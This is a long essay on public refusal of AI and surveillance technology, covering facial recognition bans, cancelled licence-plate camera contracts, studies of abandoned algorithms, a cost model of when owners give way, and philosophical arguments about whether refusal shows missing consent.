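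San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own agencies, including the police, from using facial recognition when its Board of Supervisors voted 8–1 for the ban in May 2019. The same law required departments to get the board's approval before buying other surveillance technology. Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, passed bans that year, and Boston followed in June 2020. Portland, Oregon, went further that September by also banning private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public, such as shops.

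Supporters of the bans on facial recognition gave two different reasons. Some cited research showing that the software made more mistakes with women and people with darker skin, and the risk of wrongful arrests. Improving the software's accuracy could resolve that objection. Others feared that accurate software would be worse, because it would let police identify anyone who attended a protest or visited a clinic.

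Most of these laws bind only the city that passed them. The Transportation Security Administration can still use its cameras at San Francisco's airport, because a city cannot regulate a federal agency. Police can also get around the restrictions by asking other forces to run searches for them. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that officers had done this in San Francisco and in Austin, which had also restricted the technology.

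Some governments later loosened their rules. New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020, but in July 2022, with murders rising sharply, its council voted to let police use it to investigate violent crimes. In 2021 Virginia required local police to get the legislature's authorisation before using the technology, but in 2022 it allowed them to use software that met an accuracy standard. Neither the restrictions nor the later changes were necessarily mistakes. Voters were unusually concerned about police power after the murder of George Floyd in May 2020, and their concern about crime had grown by 2022.

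Police in New Orleans did not follow even the city's looser rules, which allowed searches only for specific suspects in specific investigations. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that for two years they had received live alerts from a private network of cameras that scanned passers-by for wanted people. A council can pass a ban quickly, but enforcing it requires someone to keep checking what the police use.

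### Licence-plate cameras

Drivers have even less chance to refuse a licence-plate camera, because the law requires them to keep their plates visible. The camera photographs every passing car, and software records the plate number, time, place, and often the car's make and colour. Police can then search these records to see where a car has been. Flock Safety, the best-known American supplier, lets police forces share their records, so an officer may be able to search cameras in thousands of other places.

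Many councils had approved Flock's cameras to find stolen cars. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local police had been searching Flock's network for federal immigration officers. Residents who had accepted the cameras for their original purpose did not necessarily support using them for deportations, and some began attending council meetings.

In Austin, Texas, dozens of people spoke against renewing the city's contract with Flock. The city manager withdrew the renewal before the council could vote on it, and the contract ended that June. Evanston, Illinois, ended its contract in August, after a state audit found that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection access to data from Illinois cameras, contrary to state law. Flock took the cameras down and then put them back up without the city's permission. Evanston ordered the company to remove them again, and in the meantime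 city workers covered them with plastic bags.

In Denver, the council's power to block a surveillance contract depended on the contract's price. The council unanimously rejected a $666,000 extension of the Flock contract in May 2025. The mayor's office then arranged a shorter extension for $498,500, just under the $500,000 at which a contract needed the council's approval.

More cities cancelled their Flock camera contracts in 2026. Santa Cruz, California, which had banned predictive policing software in 2020, ended its contract in January. In nearby Mountain View, the police chief switched the cameras off in February after discovering that outside agencies had searched the city's data without permission, and the council then ended the contract.

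Councils could act quickly partly because they were giving up little. A Flock contract costs a city far less than a data centre might bring in, the company leases the cameras and can remove them, and the police had managed without them a few years earlier. Flock also had no legal claim to a renewal when its contract ended, whereas Saline Township's developer had a legal argument that it should be allowed to build.

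The cancellations also protected people who had no vote, such as visitors from other towns and immigrants who are not citizens, who pass the same cameras as everyone else. They could speak at a council meeting in Santa Cruz or Evanston, but an immigrant who feared deportation had good reason not to give their name and address at a public microphone. Residents with less to lose did most of the speaking. The protection is limited, because a driver who leaves either city may pass another police force's cameras a few minutes later.

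## When refusal changes a deployment

Evanston got rid of its licence-plate cameras after an audit showed who had been using the data. Researchers have collected dozens of similar cases in which a company or public body dropped an automated system that people objected to. These collections help explain why some refusals change a deployment and others do not, although they contain many more publicised disputes than quiet ones.

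### Forty campaigns against algorithms

In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) traced 40 campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful. They searched three databases of AI incidents, consulted campaigners and other researchers, and built a timeline of each case from news reports, court papers and social media. The system's owner had abandoned it in 24 cases, and it was still in use in the other 16. The owner is whoever has the power to stop using the system, such as the company that made it or an agency that bought it.

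"The Fall of an Algorithm" divides campaigns to abandon an algorithm into six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. Pittsburgh's experiment with predictive policing, software that forecasts where crimes will happen, illustrates the phases. The city began the experiment with Carnegie Mellon University researchers in February 2017 without telling the public. People discovered it in October 2018, when the researchers published a paper. Students then diagnosed the problem by requesting public records, which showed that the city had not meaningfully consulted the neighbourhoods concerned. In June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder, they disseminated their criticism through online teach-ins and a petition that gathered 3,600 signatures. The city entered the dialogue by saying that the pilot had already ended. In September the council decided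 to ban predictive policing permanently. The death phase covers what happens after such a decision, including whether anyone compensates the people a system harmed.

Campaigns can skip phases or go back to earlier ones, and a few take only days. In May 2023, NPR reported that the US National Eating Disorders Association had dismissed its helpline staff after they decided to unionise, and planned to direct people to its chatbot, Tessa, instead. Five days later, an activist posted screenshots of Tessa giving advice that could trigger an eating disorder, such as advice to count calories. A vice-president of the association accused her of lying and later retracted the accusation. Two days after her post, the association announced that it was closing Tessa.

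Most owners who abandoned a system did so without a court or legislature forcing them. Few explained why in public, and those who did often mentioned the harm. Cases that courts or regulators decided took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, a state formula cut the care budgets of people with disabilities, and their lawyers spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to reach a settlement. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) traces the same case over fourteen years. Idaho first claimed that the formula was a trade secret, so the plaintiffs argued instead that they had no fair chance to contest the cuts. The 2017 settlement required the state to replace the formula, but it had not finished doing so by 2026.

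By comparing quick abandonments with slow ones, Johnson and colleagues identified seven factors that mattered:

- whether the people affected use the system themselves, because owners dropped consumer products sooner than systems that organisations applied to people who might not know about them
- why the owner wants the system, since critics can dispute a reason once they know it
- how many other processes depend on it
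- whether the owner announced it before using it
- whether outsiders can test it
- how visible the criticism is, especially in the press
- whether lawmakers and regulators are willing to act, and whom the law holds responsible

Missouri's plan for assessing home care shows how early notice and outside testing work together. The state published its formula for comment before using it. Legal aid groups and researchers worked with home-care nurses to estimate the effect on 1,200 patients and found that many would lose care. Missouri dropped the formula before anyone lost care because of it. In Jordan, by contrast, officials refused to reveal all the poverty indicators that an algorithm used to allocate cash assistance. They changed part of the algorithm after complaints but kept using it.

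Most owners who dropped a system let its past decisions stand. British exam boards were an exception in 2020, when they replaced every A-level grade that an algorithm had set. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people after its algorithm cut their home care, but paid nothing to hundreds of others in the same position.

### PredPol's new names

Johnson and colleagues count a product as abandoned if at least one customer has dropped it, so their 24 abandonments include PredPol, a predictive policing system that many American police forces used. Its best-known customer, the Los Angeles police, stopped using it in 2020 according to *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), or in 2019 according to Johnson and colleagues' list of cases. Local campaigners had opposed it for years, but the police chief, Michel Moore, said he was ending it because of budget constraints caused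 by the pandemic.

PredPol still had contracts elsewhere, and about 38 cities were using it in 2021, according to the digital rights group EFF. By then the company had renamed itself Geolitica and dropped the word "predictive" from its slogan, which now described its business as community policing based on data. In 2023 SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detection system ShotSpotter, was buying much of Geolitica's business, including its staff, patents and customers, according to a WIRED report quoted in Techdirt's *ShotSpotter Looking To Compound Bad Cop Tech Ideas By Acquiring Predictive Policing* (2023). SoundThinking had already bought HunchLab, PredPol's main competitor, in 2018.

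SoundThinking sells police forces ResourceRouter, a product that directs patrols. SoundThinking (2025) announced in a press release that the product's customer base had more than doubled in 2024, but did not give the number of customers. The company maintains versions of PredPol's algorithms, though ResourceRouter is not simply PredPol under another name. The market for this kind of software was growing four years after the Los Angeles police dropped PredPol.

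### What incident records and developers report

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, looked for abandonments in a public database of AI incidents and controversies that had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They found 143 cases by searching for words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal". They excluded 52, mostly because the case did not involve an AI system or because the owner had only updated the system or had brought it back. That left 91 abandonments, about 4% of the database. In 77 of them (85%), the owner had already deployed the system.

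They also surveyed 28 people who design, build or manage AI systems. These people described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and five that they thought their organisations should have abandoned. The reasons were very different from those in the database:

| Factor | Incident database (91 cases) | Survey (17 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback from users, staff, experts or the public | 45 or 48 | 8 |
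| Legal concerns | 37 or 38 | 1 |
| Problems in development, such as poor performance | 23 or 26 | 14 |
| Organisational problems, such as changed priorities | 3 or 10 | 9 |
| Lack of money, skills, time or computing power | 4 | 9 |

(Where there are two figures, the study's text and its table disagree.)

Outside objections contributed to about half the abandonments in the database. They were much rarer in the survey, where feedback was often advice the organisation had requested. Only one of the 12 abandoned systems met resistance from users. That system, which issued COVID-19 travel warnings, had also lost the support of managers and customers. Other teams gave up because they lacked reliable data or found it easier to buy a product than to build one.

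The survey is small, and Chappidi and Singh recruited for it through professional networks. The database mostly records deployed systems that caused controversy, so it was bound to contain more ethical objections. But the contrast makes sense. People outside an organisation can rarely refuse a system before they know it exists, so they have more influence over whether its owner keeps it than over whether the owner builds it.

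### What an owner weighs

Objectors often need to persuade only a few people. King points out that a small group of managers makes most of a corporation's decisions, which should make disruption especially effective against companies. Those managers have to compare what they would lose by resisting with what they would lose by giving in. Joseph Luders, a political scientist, used this comparison to explain the results of American civil rights campaigns. His *Local Struggles* (2012) examines how businesses and officials estimated both losses, including how supporters and opponents of segregation might react.

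For a company or public body that runs an AI system, the comparison can be written as an inequality. The owner gives way when:

*lost margin + reputational damage + legal and delay costs > value of keeping the system + cost of giving way*

Lost margin is the profit the owner loses when customers, workers or suppliers refuse. Only losses that giving way would prevent should count, because changing course won't bring back a customer who has gone for good. The value of keeping the system is how much better the system is for the owner than the next best option. The cost of giving way includes replacing the system, breaking contracts and encouraging other people to make demands.

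That last cost also depends on what competitors do. In 1960, the managers of two national chain stores in Austin, Texas, refused to desegregate their lunch counters unless locally owned stores joined them, because they did not want white customers to single out the chains (Biggs and Andrews, 2015, *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success*). Britain's supermarkets had a similar reason to reject GM ingredients together.

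Suppose a photo app earns $24 a year in profit from each of its five million subscribers and adds a tool that makes AI pictures of their friends. After complaints, the company expects to lose 20,000 subscribers who would stay if it removed the tool. Suppose a state benefits office uses software to decide how many hours of home care 30,000 disabled people receive. The office expects to spend $500,000 defending a lawsuit and thinks it has a 30% chance of having to pay another $4 million, which adds $1.2 million to its expected cost. The figures below are also invented and cover the next year.

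| | Photo app | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Lost margin | $480,000 | $0 |
| Reputational damage | $700,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Legal and delay costs | $300,000 | $1,700,000 |
| **Total cost of resisting** | **$1,480,000** | **$2,700,000** |
| Value of keeping the system | $900,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Cost of giving way | $100,000 | $5,000,000 |
| **Total needed to change the decision** | **$1,000,000** | **$7,000,000** |
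| Decision | Remove it | Keep it |

The photo company removes its tool although only 0.4% of subscribers are leaving. If cancellations were its only worry, it would remove the tool only after nearly 42,000 of them. It could do better still by asking the friends for permission first. If that kept two-thirds of the tool's earnings, cost $150,000 to set up and ended nine-tenths of the trouble, the company would be about $880,000 better off than if it resisted, compared with $480,000 if it removed the tool. Owners can often find a compromise like this, which is one reason so many disputes end with an opt-in or a new rule.

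The benefits office loses no margin because its claimants cannot go anywhere else. It also dismissed its human assessors when it bought the software, so hiring and training new ones would cost $5 million. The harm to people who lose their care does not enter the calculation unless somebody, such as a court, can make the office pay for it. If a judge allowed a class action and the possible payment rose to $20 million, resisting would cost the office $7.5 million and it would give way.

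A backup plan would have a similar effect. If the office still had enough assessors on staff, the cost of dropping the software might fall to $500,000, and the office would drop it even without the larger lawsuit. The British exam boards had a backup in 2020. Their algorithm affected university places across the country, but teachers had already assessed the same students, so the boards could replace its grades within about a week.

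### Five conditions

Outsiders rarely know an owner's real figures, and after a campaign succeeds, anyone can say that the costs must have been high enough. A fair test needs conditions that people can check before they know the result. The inequality suggests five:

- People can see the system or its effects.
- They can do without it, so refusing does not cost them too much.
- The owner depends on them, or on an intermediary that they can influence, such as a supermarket or a school district.
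- The owner can easily remove the system.
- The demand is specific enough for the owner to know what would satisfy it.

If these conditions matter, campaigns that meet all five should win more than campaigns that meet only one or two. The table applies them to twelve disputes.

| Dispute | Visible | Can do without | Owner depends | Easy to remove | Specific demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
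| Lotus MarketPlace | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | Withdrawn, then displaced |
| inBloom | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | Withdrawn, then displaced |
| Instagram's AI pictures | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | Withdrawn, perhaps temporarily |
| Hollywood writers | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | Restricted by contract |
| Google and Project Maven | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | Displaced |
| Saline Township's data centre | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes | Restricted by contract |
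| GM food in British supermarkets | no | yes | yes | partly | yes | Withdrawn |
| Threshing machines in 1830 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | Withdrawn in many places |
| Replacement of GPT-4o in 2025 | yes | no | partly | yes | yes | Delayed |
| OpenAI's Pentagon deal | partly | yes | partly | no | partly | Restricted by contract |
| Meta's training on Europeans' posts | no | no | no | partly | yes | Delayed, then opt-out |
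| DNA tests for UK asylum seekers | yes | no | no | yes | yes | Unchanged at first, apart from messaging |

The answers are rough judgements made with the outcomes already known, which makes the conditions look more accurate than they are. Eleven of the twelve disputes changed something, probably because people write less about refusals that achieve nothing. Still, the results roughly fit the inequality. Three of the five campaigns that met every condition ended in withdrawal. The three campaigns with a "no" under either dependence or doing without the system, and a "no" or "partly" under the other, got a delay or no immediate change.

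The conditions are much less useful for predicting whether a victory lasts, because a system that its owner can easily drop is often easy for a competitor to take over. Pupils' records and consumer lists passed to new owners, and other contractors took over Project Maven.

### Cases that do not fit

British shoppers could not see GM soya in their food, but they rejected it because campaigners told them it was there. Visibility therefore matters less if someone else can find out about a system and tell the people it affects, as journalists did with Flock's cameras.

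The farm labourers of 1830 are a more serious exception, because farmers had little reason to fear losing them. The labourers imposed costs by breaking machines, and some farmers had never valued the machines much in the first place. A low value on the right-hand side of the inequality made up for weak bargaining power. Pi and colleagues, who analysed 43 disputes over AI, argue that strength in one factor cannot make up for weakness in another. They give three examples of well-organised, highly visible campaigns that failed:

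- Google employees protested against Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government, but the contract prevented Google from withdrawing its services.
- Campaigners challenged facial recognition in São Paulo's metro, which the authorities defended by citing public safety and the money already spent.
- An open letter in 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful AI models, which would have meant AI companies interrupting their main business.

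These failures are also consistent with owners weighing the pressure on them against what they would lose by giving way, since in each case the owner stood to lose a great deal. Publicity was not enough to move these owners, but greater pressure might have been. Pi and colleagues add that most of the harms in these cases had not yet happened, which made them harder for critics to prove. In the four disputes that ended within a year, including those over Tessa and the A-level grades, people could point to harm that had already happened, and the owner could switch to an alternative with little loss.

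Saline Township met nearly every condition but still got a data centre. The inequality includes only the owner's costs. The people refusing have costs too, and the developer could afford a long court case more easily than the township could. The Hollywood writers were able to hold out for months. A sixth condition might therefore be that the people refusing can hold out for longer than the owner expects.

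The two protests over GPT-4o are harder to explain. OpenAI gave way to the first but not the second, although the conditions in the table had hardly changed. Keeping the model may have mattered less to OpenAI by then, but no one could have predicted that from the conditions.

Some owners act on conviction rather than by weighing these costs. In *Vacillators or Resisters?*, Turner and De Fazio tested Luders's model on Northern Ireland's government during the civil rights marches of 1968. The model predicts that officials who face high costs on both sides will waver between small concessions and repression, but William Craig, the home affairs minister, resisted throughout. He banned marches without police advice to do so, lost his post, and continued to oppose the movement for years. Turner and De Fazio conclude that the model needs to include ideology and emotion. Conviction can also make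 an owner give way sooner. When users complained in 2020 that Twitter's image-cropping software favoured white faces, the company accepted the criticism at once and later stopped using the software.

### Would the system have failed anyway?

Companies and governments abandon many systems that nobody has refused. If an owner was about to drop a system because it worked badly, protest may have changed only how the decision was announced. Redden and colleagues offer some support for this view. They found 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled, and recorded every factor that seemed to have influenced each decision. Officials' doubts about effectiveness were the most common factor, in 31 cases. Criticism or protest from civil society played a part in 26, critical media coverage in 24, and legal action in 19.

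Critics worried that the language model Alpaca would spread misinformation, but when Stanford University took it offline in 2023, a university spokesperson mentioned the cost of running it, according to Chappidi and Singh. In Pittsburgh, the police pilot had ended before the council banned it, according to the city.

It is often hard to tell whether a deployment changed because people refused it or because its owners doubted it worked. Missouri's officials got their evidence that the formula would work badly from its opponents. Owners' explanations are not much help, since a company may credit "feedback" for dropping a failing product in order to seem responsive, or blame the budget for a decision that protesters forced on it so as not to encourage them. Even if refusal only brings a decision forward by a year, that can matter a great deal to someone whose care a formula has cut.

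The studies also overstate how often refusal succeeds. Owners abandoned 60% of the systems in Johnson and colleagues' collection and about 4% of those in the incident database. Neither figure is a success rate, because Johnson and colleagues chose well-documented cases from a range of domains, and many incidents in the database may have had no campaign behind them.

The distortion could be large. Suppose people start 1,000 campaigns and 100 succeed. If reporters cover 60% of the successes and 10% of the failures, they will write about 60 successful campaigns and 90 failed ones. A researcher who relies on their stories will find a success rate of 40%, four times the true rate. Combining studies does not solve this problem, because the studies share many cases. Pi and colleagues, for example, drew many of their candidates from Johnson and colleagues' 40.

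Redden and colleagues collected 61 systems, all of which governments had paused or cancelled. Journalists criticised 24 of them, but they may have criticised just as large a share of the systems that governments kept. Without those systems for comparison, nobody can tell whether the criticism made a difference.

### The comparison that would settle it

Research on the American civil rights movement provides a model for studying when refusal changes a deployment. In February 1960, four Black students in Greensboro, North Carolina, sat down at a lunch counter that served only white customers. By mid-April, students had started sit-ins in more than 60 cities. Nashville's lunch counters desegregated in May and Greensboro's in July. But Atlanta and Memphis resisted despite continuing protest, and some cities desegregated without any protest of their own, so successful sit-ins alone could not show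 whether protest had mattered.

Biggs and Andrews therefore compared 334 southern cities, including many without protests. They controlled for factors that might have produced both protest and desegregation, such as local civil rights organisations, a favourable political climate and economic conditions. A sit-in still greatly increased the chance that a city would desegregate. Protests in nearby cities also increased it, as did desegregation there over time. These results are evidence against the sceptics in that field, who argue that protest is too rare or protesters too weak to change much. However, the movement was unusually large and disciplined, and sit-ins physically disrupted business in a way that deleting an app does not.

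A similar study of AI would need one system with many separate owners. Licence-plate cameras would be suitable, because hundreds of cities lease them and have to decide at intervals whether to renew. Researchers could record which cities had organised opposition and compare renewals before and after it began:

*effect of refusal = change in cancellations where people refused − change in cancellations where they did not*

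If cancellations rose from 5% to 30% of renewals in cities with opposition, and from 4% to 12% in cities without it, the effect of opposition would be 25 − 8, or 17 percentage points. Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that affected all the cities equally, such as a price rise or a fault in the cameras.

The researchers would still have to check that the two groups of cities would have followed similar trends without the opposition. Opposition might be strongest where the cameras worked worst or where the council already wanted to cancel. Caprettini and Voth solved a similar problem by using soil to explain where farmers bought threshing machines. For council meetings, the researchers might use storms that kept people at home on the night of a vote. Cities without opposition could also cancel because of what they had seen in neighboring cities, as happened with lunch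 counters, and the formula would then underestimate the effect. To measure displacement, the researchers would need to check a few years later whether each city had bought the same thing from someone else.

This method cannot explain a decision that only one owner makes, such as OpenAI's decision to keep its Pentagon contract, because there is no comparable case. The best evidence for such decisions comes from inside the organization. Turner and De Fazio could study Craig's motives because they had cabinet papers and letters from the police. AI companies rarely publish similar records, so outsiders mostly rely on leaks, such as the internal messages about Greg Brockman's political donations.

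## Does public refusal show that consent is missing?

People who refuse an AI system often fail to change it, but their refusal may still show that its owner had no right to impose it. Gary Marcus based his call for a boycott partly on the lack of public consent. In its announcement *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, likewise accuses AI companies of proceeding without "broad public consent".

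Spelled out, the complaint is an argument in four steps:

1. Deploying AI changes the lives of many people, including people who do not use it.
2. Imposing such a change is legitimate only if the people affected consent.
3. Widespread refusal is evidence that they have not consented.
4. The deployment therefore lacks legitimacy until its owner changes it or the people affected approve it.

A decision is legitimate if whoever makes it has the right to make it, whether or not the decision is good. An elected council can legitimately sign a foolish contract, and a hospital that secretly tests a drug on its patients acts illegitimately even if the drug cures them.

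### Which effects count

Almost everything a business does affects people who never agreed to it, but even a large effect on someone's life doesn't automatically give them a say. A new supermarket may ruin the corner shop, but few people think the shopkeeper should be able to forbid it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagines four men proposing marriage to the same woman. Her answer will greatly affect all four, yet nobody would suggest that all five should vote on whom she marries.

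None of the four men was entitled to marry the woman, whereas Idaho's formula cut the care budgets of disabled people who were already entitled to care. The first step of the argument therefore works better if it covers only effects on things people have a claim to, such as their bodies, legal entitlements or likeness. It also matters whether people can reasonably avoid the effect and whether anyone can undo it. By these standards, a chatbot in Firefox's sidebar is a minor imposition and Idaho's formula was a serious one.

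It is harder to say whether consent is missing when an illustrator loses commissions to an image generator. The loss may be severe and permanent, but she had no right to her clients' business. Her complaint is stronger if the developer trained the generator on her drawings without asking her.

Exposing people to a risk can be an imposition even if no harm occurs, as when someone stores explosives in a terraced house. Small effects can also add up. One company that automates some of its office work changes little, but thousands doing so could transform a country's job market. No single company would have imposed that change, so the public would have nobody to refuse. A legislature could still regulate the combined effect, as it does with traffic and pollution.

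### A veto for everyone

Doctors can ask each patient for consent because they can treat one patient and leave the next alone. A city can't install licence-plate cameras only for the drivers who agree to them. If the cameras needed everyone's consent, a single driver could block them. Suppose a system affects 1,000 people, each of whom has a 99% chance of agreeing to it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is:

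*0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004*

That is about one in 23,000, for a proposal that nearly everyone supports.

A universal veto would also ignore people who want the technology. A deaf passenger who relies on AI captions for station announcements would lose them because another passenger disliked the software. In September 2026, users in Florida and California who objected to the prospect of slower progress sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally restrained competition by agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Delay can also lead to deaths, as the estimates for Golden Rice suggest even if they are heavily discounted. And a veto protects existing arrangements that nobody consented to either.

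John Locke, the English philosopher most closely associated with government by consent, argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that each person must consent to join a political society, but that the majority then decides for all of them. He thought unanimity was almost impossible, since illness and business alone would keep many people away from any assembly.

A modern version of the second step would replace each person's consent with authorisation by a fair democratic procedure. The people affected, or representatives they can remove, would learn what was proposed, have an equal say, and be able to reconsider the decision later. Someone who lost the vote would not have consented the way a patient consents to treatment, but their view would have been taken into account.

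This version is more plausible, but it has problems too. The people who can vote are rarely the same people who are affected. Immigrants who can't vote drive past Evanston's cameras, and Hermantown's data centre will have neighbours in another state. A majority may also approve something it has no right to approve. If British voters had backed DNA tests for asylum seekers, the applicants would still have given their samples under threat. Democratic authorisation therefore needs limits, and some uses of a person's body or likeness should still require that person's permission.

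AI companies can reply that they already have democratic permission. Elected legislatures allow businesses to sell whatever the law does not prohibit, and could prohibit chatbots if voters wanted them to. This general permission is surely enough for a new coffee machine. It is weaker evidence of public approval if lawmakers had never heard of the technology when they wrote the rules, or have failed to regulate it because they were divided or heavily lobbied. The companies' reply would be stronger if a legislature had debated a specific restriction and voted it down.

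### Locke's highway and Hume's ship

A billion people use ChatGPT's app each month, many more than have joined any boycott of it. If refusal shows that consent is missing, then use might show that people consent.

Locke made a similar argument about government. He held that anyone who uses a country's territory gives tacit consent to its laws, whether they own land there, lodge for a week or merely travel "freely on the highway". This consent lasts only as long as the use does, so a landowner who has given no other consent can sell the land and leave.

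The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that staying in a country does not show consent to its government when a person has no real choice about leaving. His example was a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages. Hume thought we might as well say that a man consents to a captain's authority by remaining on a ship, even though others carried him aboard asleep and he can leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning.

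Many people subject to AI are in a similar position. If all of an applicant's prospective employers screen CVs with AI, she can avoid the software only by not applying. An employee whose manager orders him to use an AI tool can resign, but he may then be unable to pay his rent. Their use of these systems is very weak evidence that they accept them.

But a person who downloads ChatGPT, enjoys it and pays $20 a month for it has knowingly chosen to use it and can stop at any time. It would be patronising to say that she has not consented. Other people fall between her and the job applicant. They would rather not use AI, but find that classmates or competitors who do are pulling ahead. They can still refuse, but refusing puts them at a greater disadvantage as more people accept.

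The American philosopher A. John Simmons set out when silence can count as consent in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). His conditions are roughly these:

- People know that the situation calls for consent and that saying nothing will count as giving it.
- They have a reasonable period in which to object, and know when it ends.
- They can object by reasonable and fairly easy means.
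- Objecting will not have extremely harmful consequences for them.

Meta's European users could object by submitting a form before a deadline, and faced no penalty for doing so. Those who read the notice and did nothing arguably met the conditions for consent. Those who overlooked it did not meet the first condition, because they did not know that Meta would treat their silence as permission. Asylum applicants in Britain knew they could refuse the DNA test, but the possible consequences of refusing were too serious for their agreement to mean much. A bystander who never notices a stranger's AI glasses meets none of the conditions. Low opt-out rates show consent only if people knew about the setting and could use it.

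Even genuine consent has a limited scope. Someone who pays for ChatGPT has agreed to exchange money for answers, but not to a data centre near somebody else's house, a contract with the Pentagon, or the development of a far more powerful model. They may know nothing about any of these, and they cannot consent on their neighbours' behalf.

### Whom refusers speak for

Refusal has the same limit. A person who cancels a subscription shows that they object but has no authority to object for anyone else. Even a large petition is compatible with overwhelming approval. The United States has roughly 265 million adults, so if 98% of them approved of ChatGPT, the other 2% would still number more than five million, enough to provide all four million signatures that QuitGPT claimed in April.

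Some refusers have authority to speak for a group. The San councils represent their communities, the Writers Guild bargains for its members, and Saline Township's residents elected the board that voted against the data centre. Campaigners usually appoint themselves, but they could still be right, and they may be the only people who can safely object, as refugee advocates were in the dispute over DNA tests. Their objections are better evidence of what is wrong with a system than of how many people oppose it.

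A representative survey is better than attendance at hearings for counting opponents. Gallup found that 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, which shows that opposition extends well beyond the people who attend hearings. But a survey is not a way to reach a decision. Respondents may know little about the proposal, and they do not have to weigh the tax revenue against the noise or live with the result.

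Whether refusal shows that consent is missing depends on what "consent" means. If it means that everyone affected must agree, a single refusal proves that consent is missing, but requiring consent would then forbid almost any public project. If a fair democratic procedure can give consent, requiring it is reasonable, but refusal no longer proves much about whether a deployment was authorised. People can check whether a fair procedure took place by looking at what officials and companies did, even if nobody has refused. The argument looks stronger than it is when someone uses the first meaning to claim that consent is missing and the second to claim that it is required.

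Even in the modest version, if many people object and can say what a system takes from them, its owner can no longer assume that everyone would approve if asked. That is a good reason to hold a vote or a proper consultation, and Benjamin's idea of informed refusal implies that the owner should do so before deployment.

### What other people's consent reveals

Even a perfect system of individual consent would leave some people exposed to decisions they had rejected. In *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) explain how people who share information about themselves can reveal facts about people who do not. Their example is the American retailer Target, which wanted to know which customers were pregnant. A few had told Target by joining its baby shower registry. Analysts studied those women's purchases, found the habits that set them apart,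 and looked for the same habits in other customers' records.

In an invented example, a shop has 100,000 customers, of whom 3,000 are pregnant, and 300 of the pregnant customers have joined the registry. Analysts use data from those 300 to derive a rule that identifies 70% of pregnant customers and wrongly flags 2% of customers who are not pregnant.

| Customers not on the registry | Number | Flagged as pregnant |
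|---|---|---|
| Pregnant | 2,700 | 1,890 |
| Not pregnant | 97,000 | 1,940 |

Because 300 women disclosed that they were pregnant, the shop can guess the same about 1,890 women who kept their pregnancies private. It also wrongly guesses that 1,940 other customers are pregnant, and they may start to receive advertisements for prams. None of these people could have prevented the guesses by staying off the registry.

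Barocas and Nissenbaum use the term "tyranny of the minority" for cases where a few people's consent decides the matter for everyone else. Withholding consent achieves less as the people who agree become a more representative sample, because the company can then infer what the others have not told it. Max Schrems's point that Meta could manage with a tenth of its European users' posts also implies that a minority's consent could be enough.

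One could reply that people have always used what they know about some people to draw conclusions about others. A doctor who learns that smokers often get lung cancer can warn a smoker who never joined a study. Whether such an inference is acceptable depends on how someone uses it. A woman might reasonably welcome a warning from her doctor but resent a voucher from a shop. This supports Barocas and Nissenbaum's own conclusion that consent should not be the only safeguard. In medicine, a review board considers whether a study is worth its risks before anyone asks a patient to consent. Barocas and Nissenbaum want society to decide in the same way which uses of data anyone may ask people to accept.

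### The service desk that closed

Consent can also affect other people by changing which services remain available. Suppose an electricity company has 10,000 customers, each of whom contacts its service desk once a month. The company adds an AI desk that answers immediately, and it keeps its promise that nobody has to use it.

Of the 10,000 customers, 6,000 are happy to use the AI desk for everything. The other 4,000 want a person for serious problems, such as a disputed bill or a threatened disconnection, but those are only a quarter of their enquiries. For the rest they choose the AI desk because it is quicker. The human desk now receives 1,000 enquiries a month, a tenth of what it received before. The company decides this is too few and closes the human desk.

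Customers agreed to use the AI desk each time they used it, but none agreed to close the human desk, because the company never asked. According to its records, customers chose AI for 90% of enquiries, although 40% of them (4,000 people) wanted to keep the human desk. Some of those 4,000 contributed to the closure by using AI to ask about opening hours.

The company could argue that shops drop unpopular products all the time without holding a vote. That argument is weaker for a company that can cut off someone's heating than for one that sells biscuits, particularly if the customer cannot switch to a supplier that still employs people to answer the phone.

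The 6,000 satisfied customers have a claim too. If the human desk costs £20,000 a month, keeping it adds £2 to every customer's monthly bill, even for those who never use it. Charging only the 4,000 would cost them £5 each. Customers might well vote 6,000 to 4,000 for closure, but the 4,000 would at least have had the chance to explain what they stood to lose. Asking customers might also lead to a better arrangement. If the cost falls in proportion to opening hours, a desk open two days out of five would add 80p a month to each bill and could still handle urgent disputes by appointment.

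Customers could choose freely between the human-staffed desk and the AI desk until the human-staffed desk closed. The same enquiry to the AI desk is no longer evidence of a preference after the closure, because customers have no alternative.

### Finding a remedy

Even if the electricity company should have asked its customers, that alone does not mean it must shut down the AI desk. It could reopen the human desk, compensate people who lost money through its mistakes, or ask customers now and follow the result. Similarly, a surgeon who operates without permission has wronged the patient, but reversing a successful operation would not be a sensible remedy.

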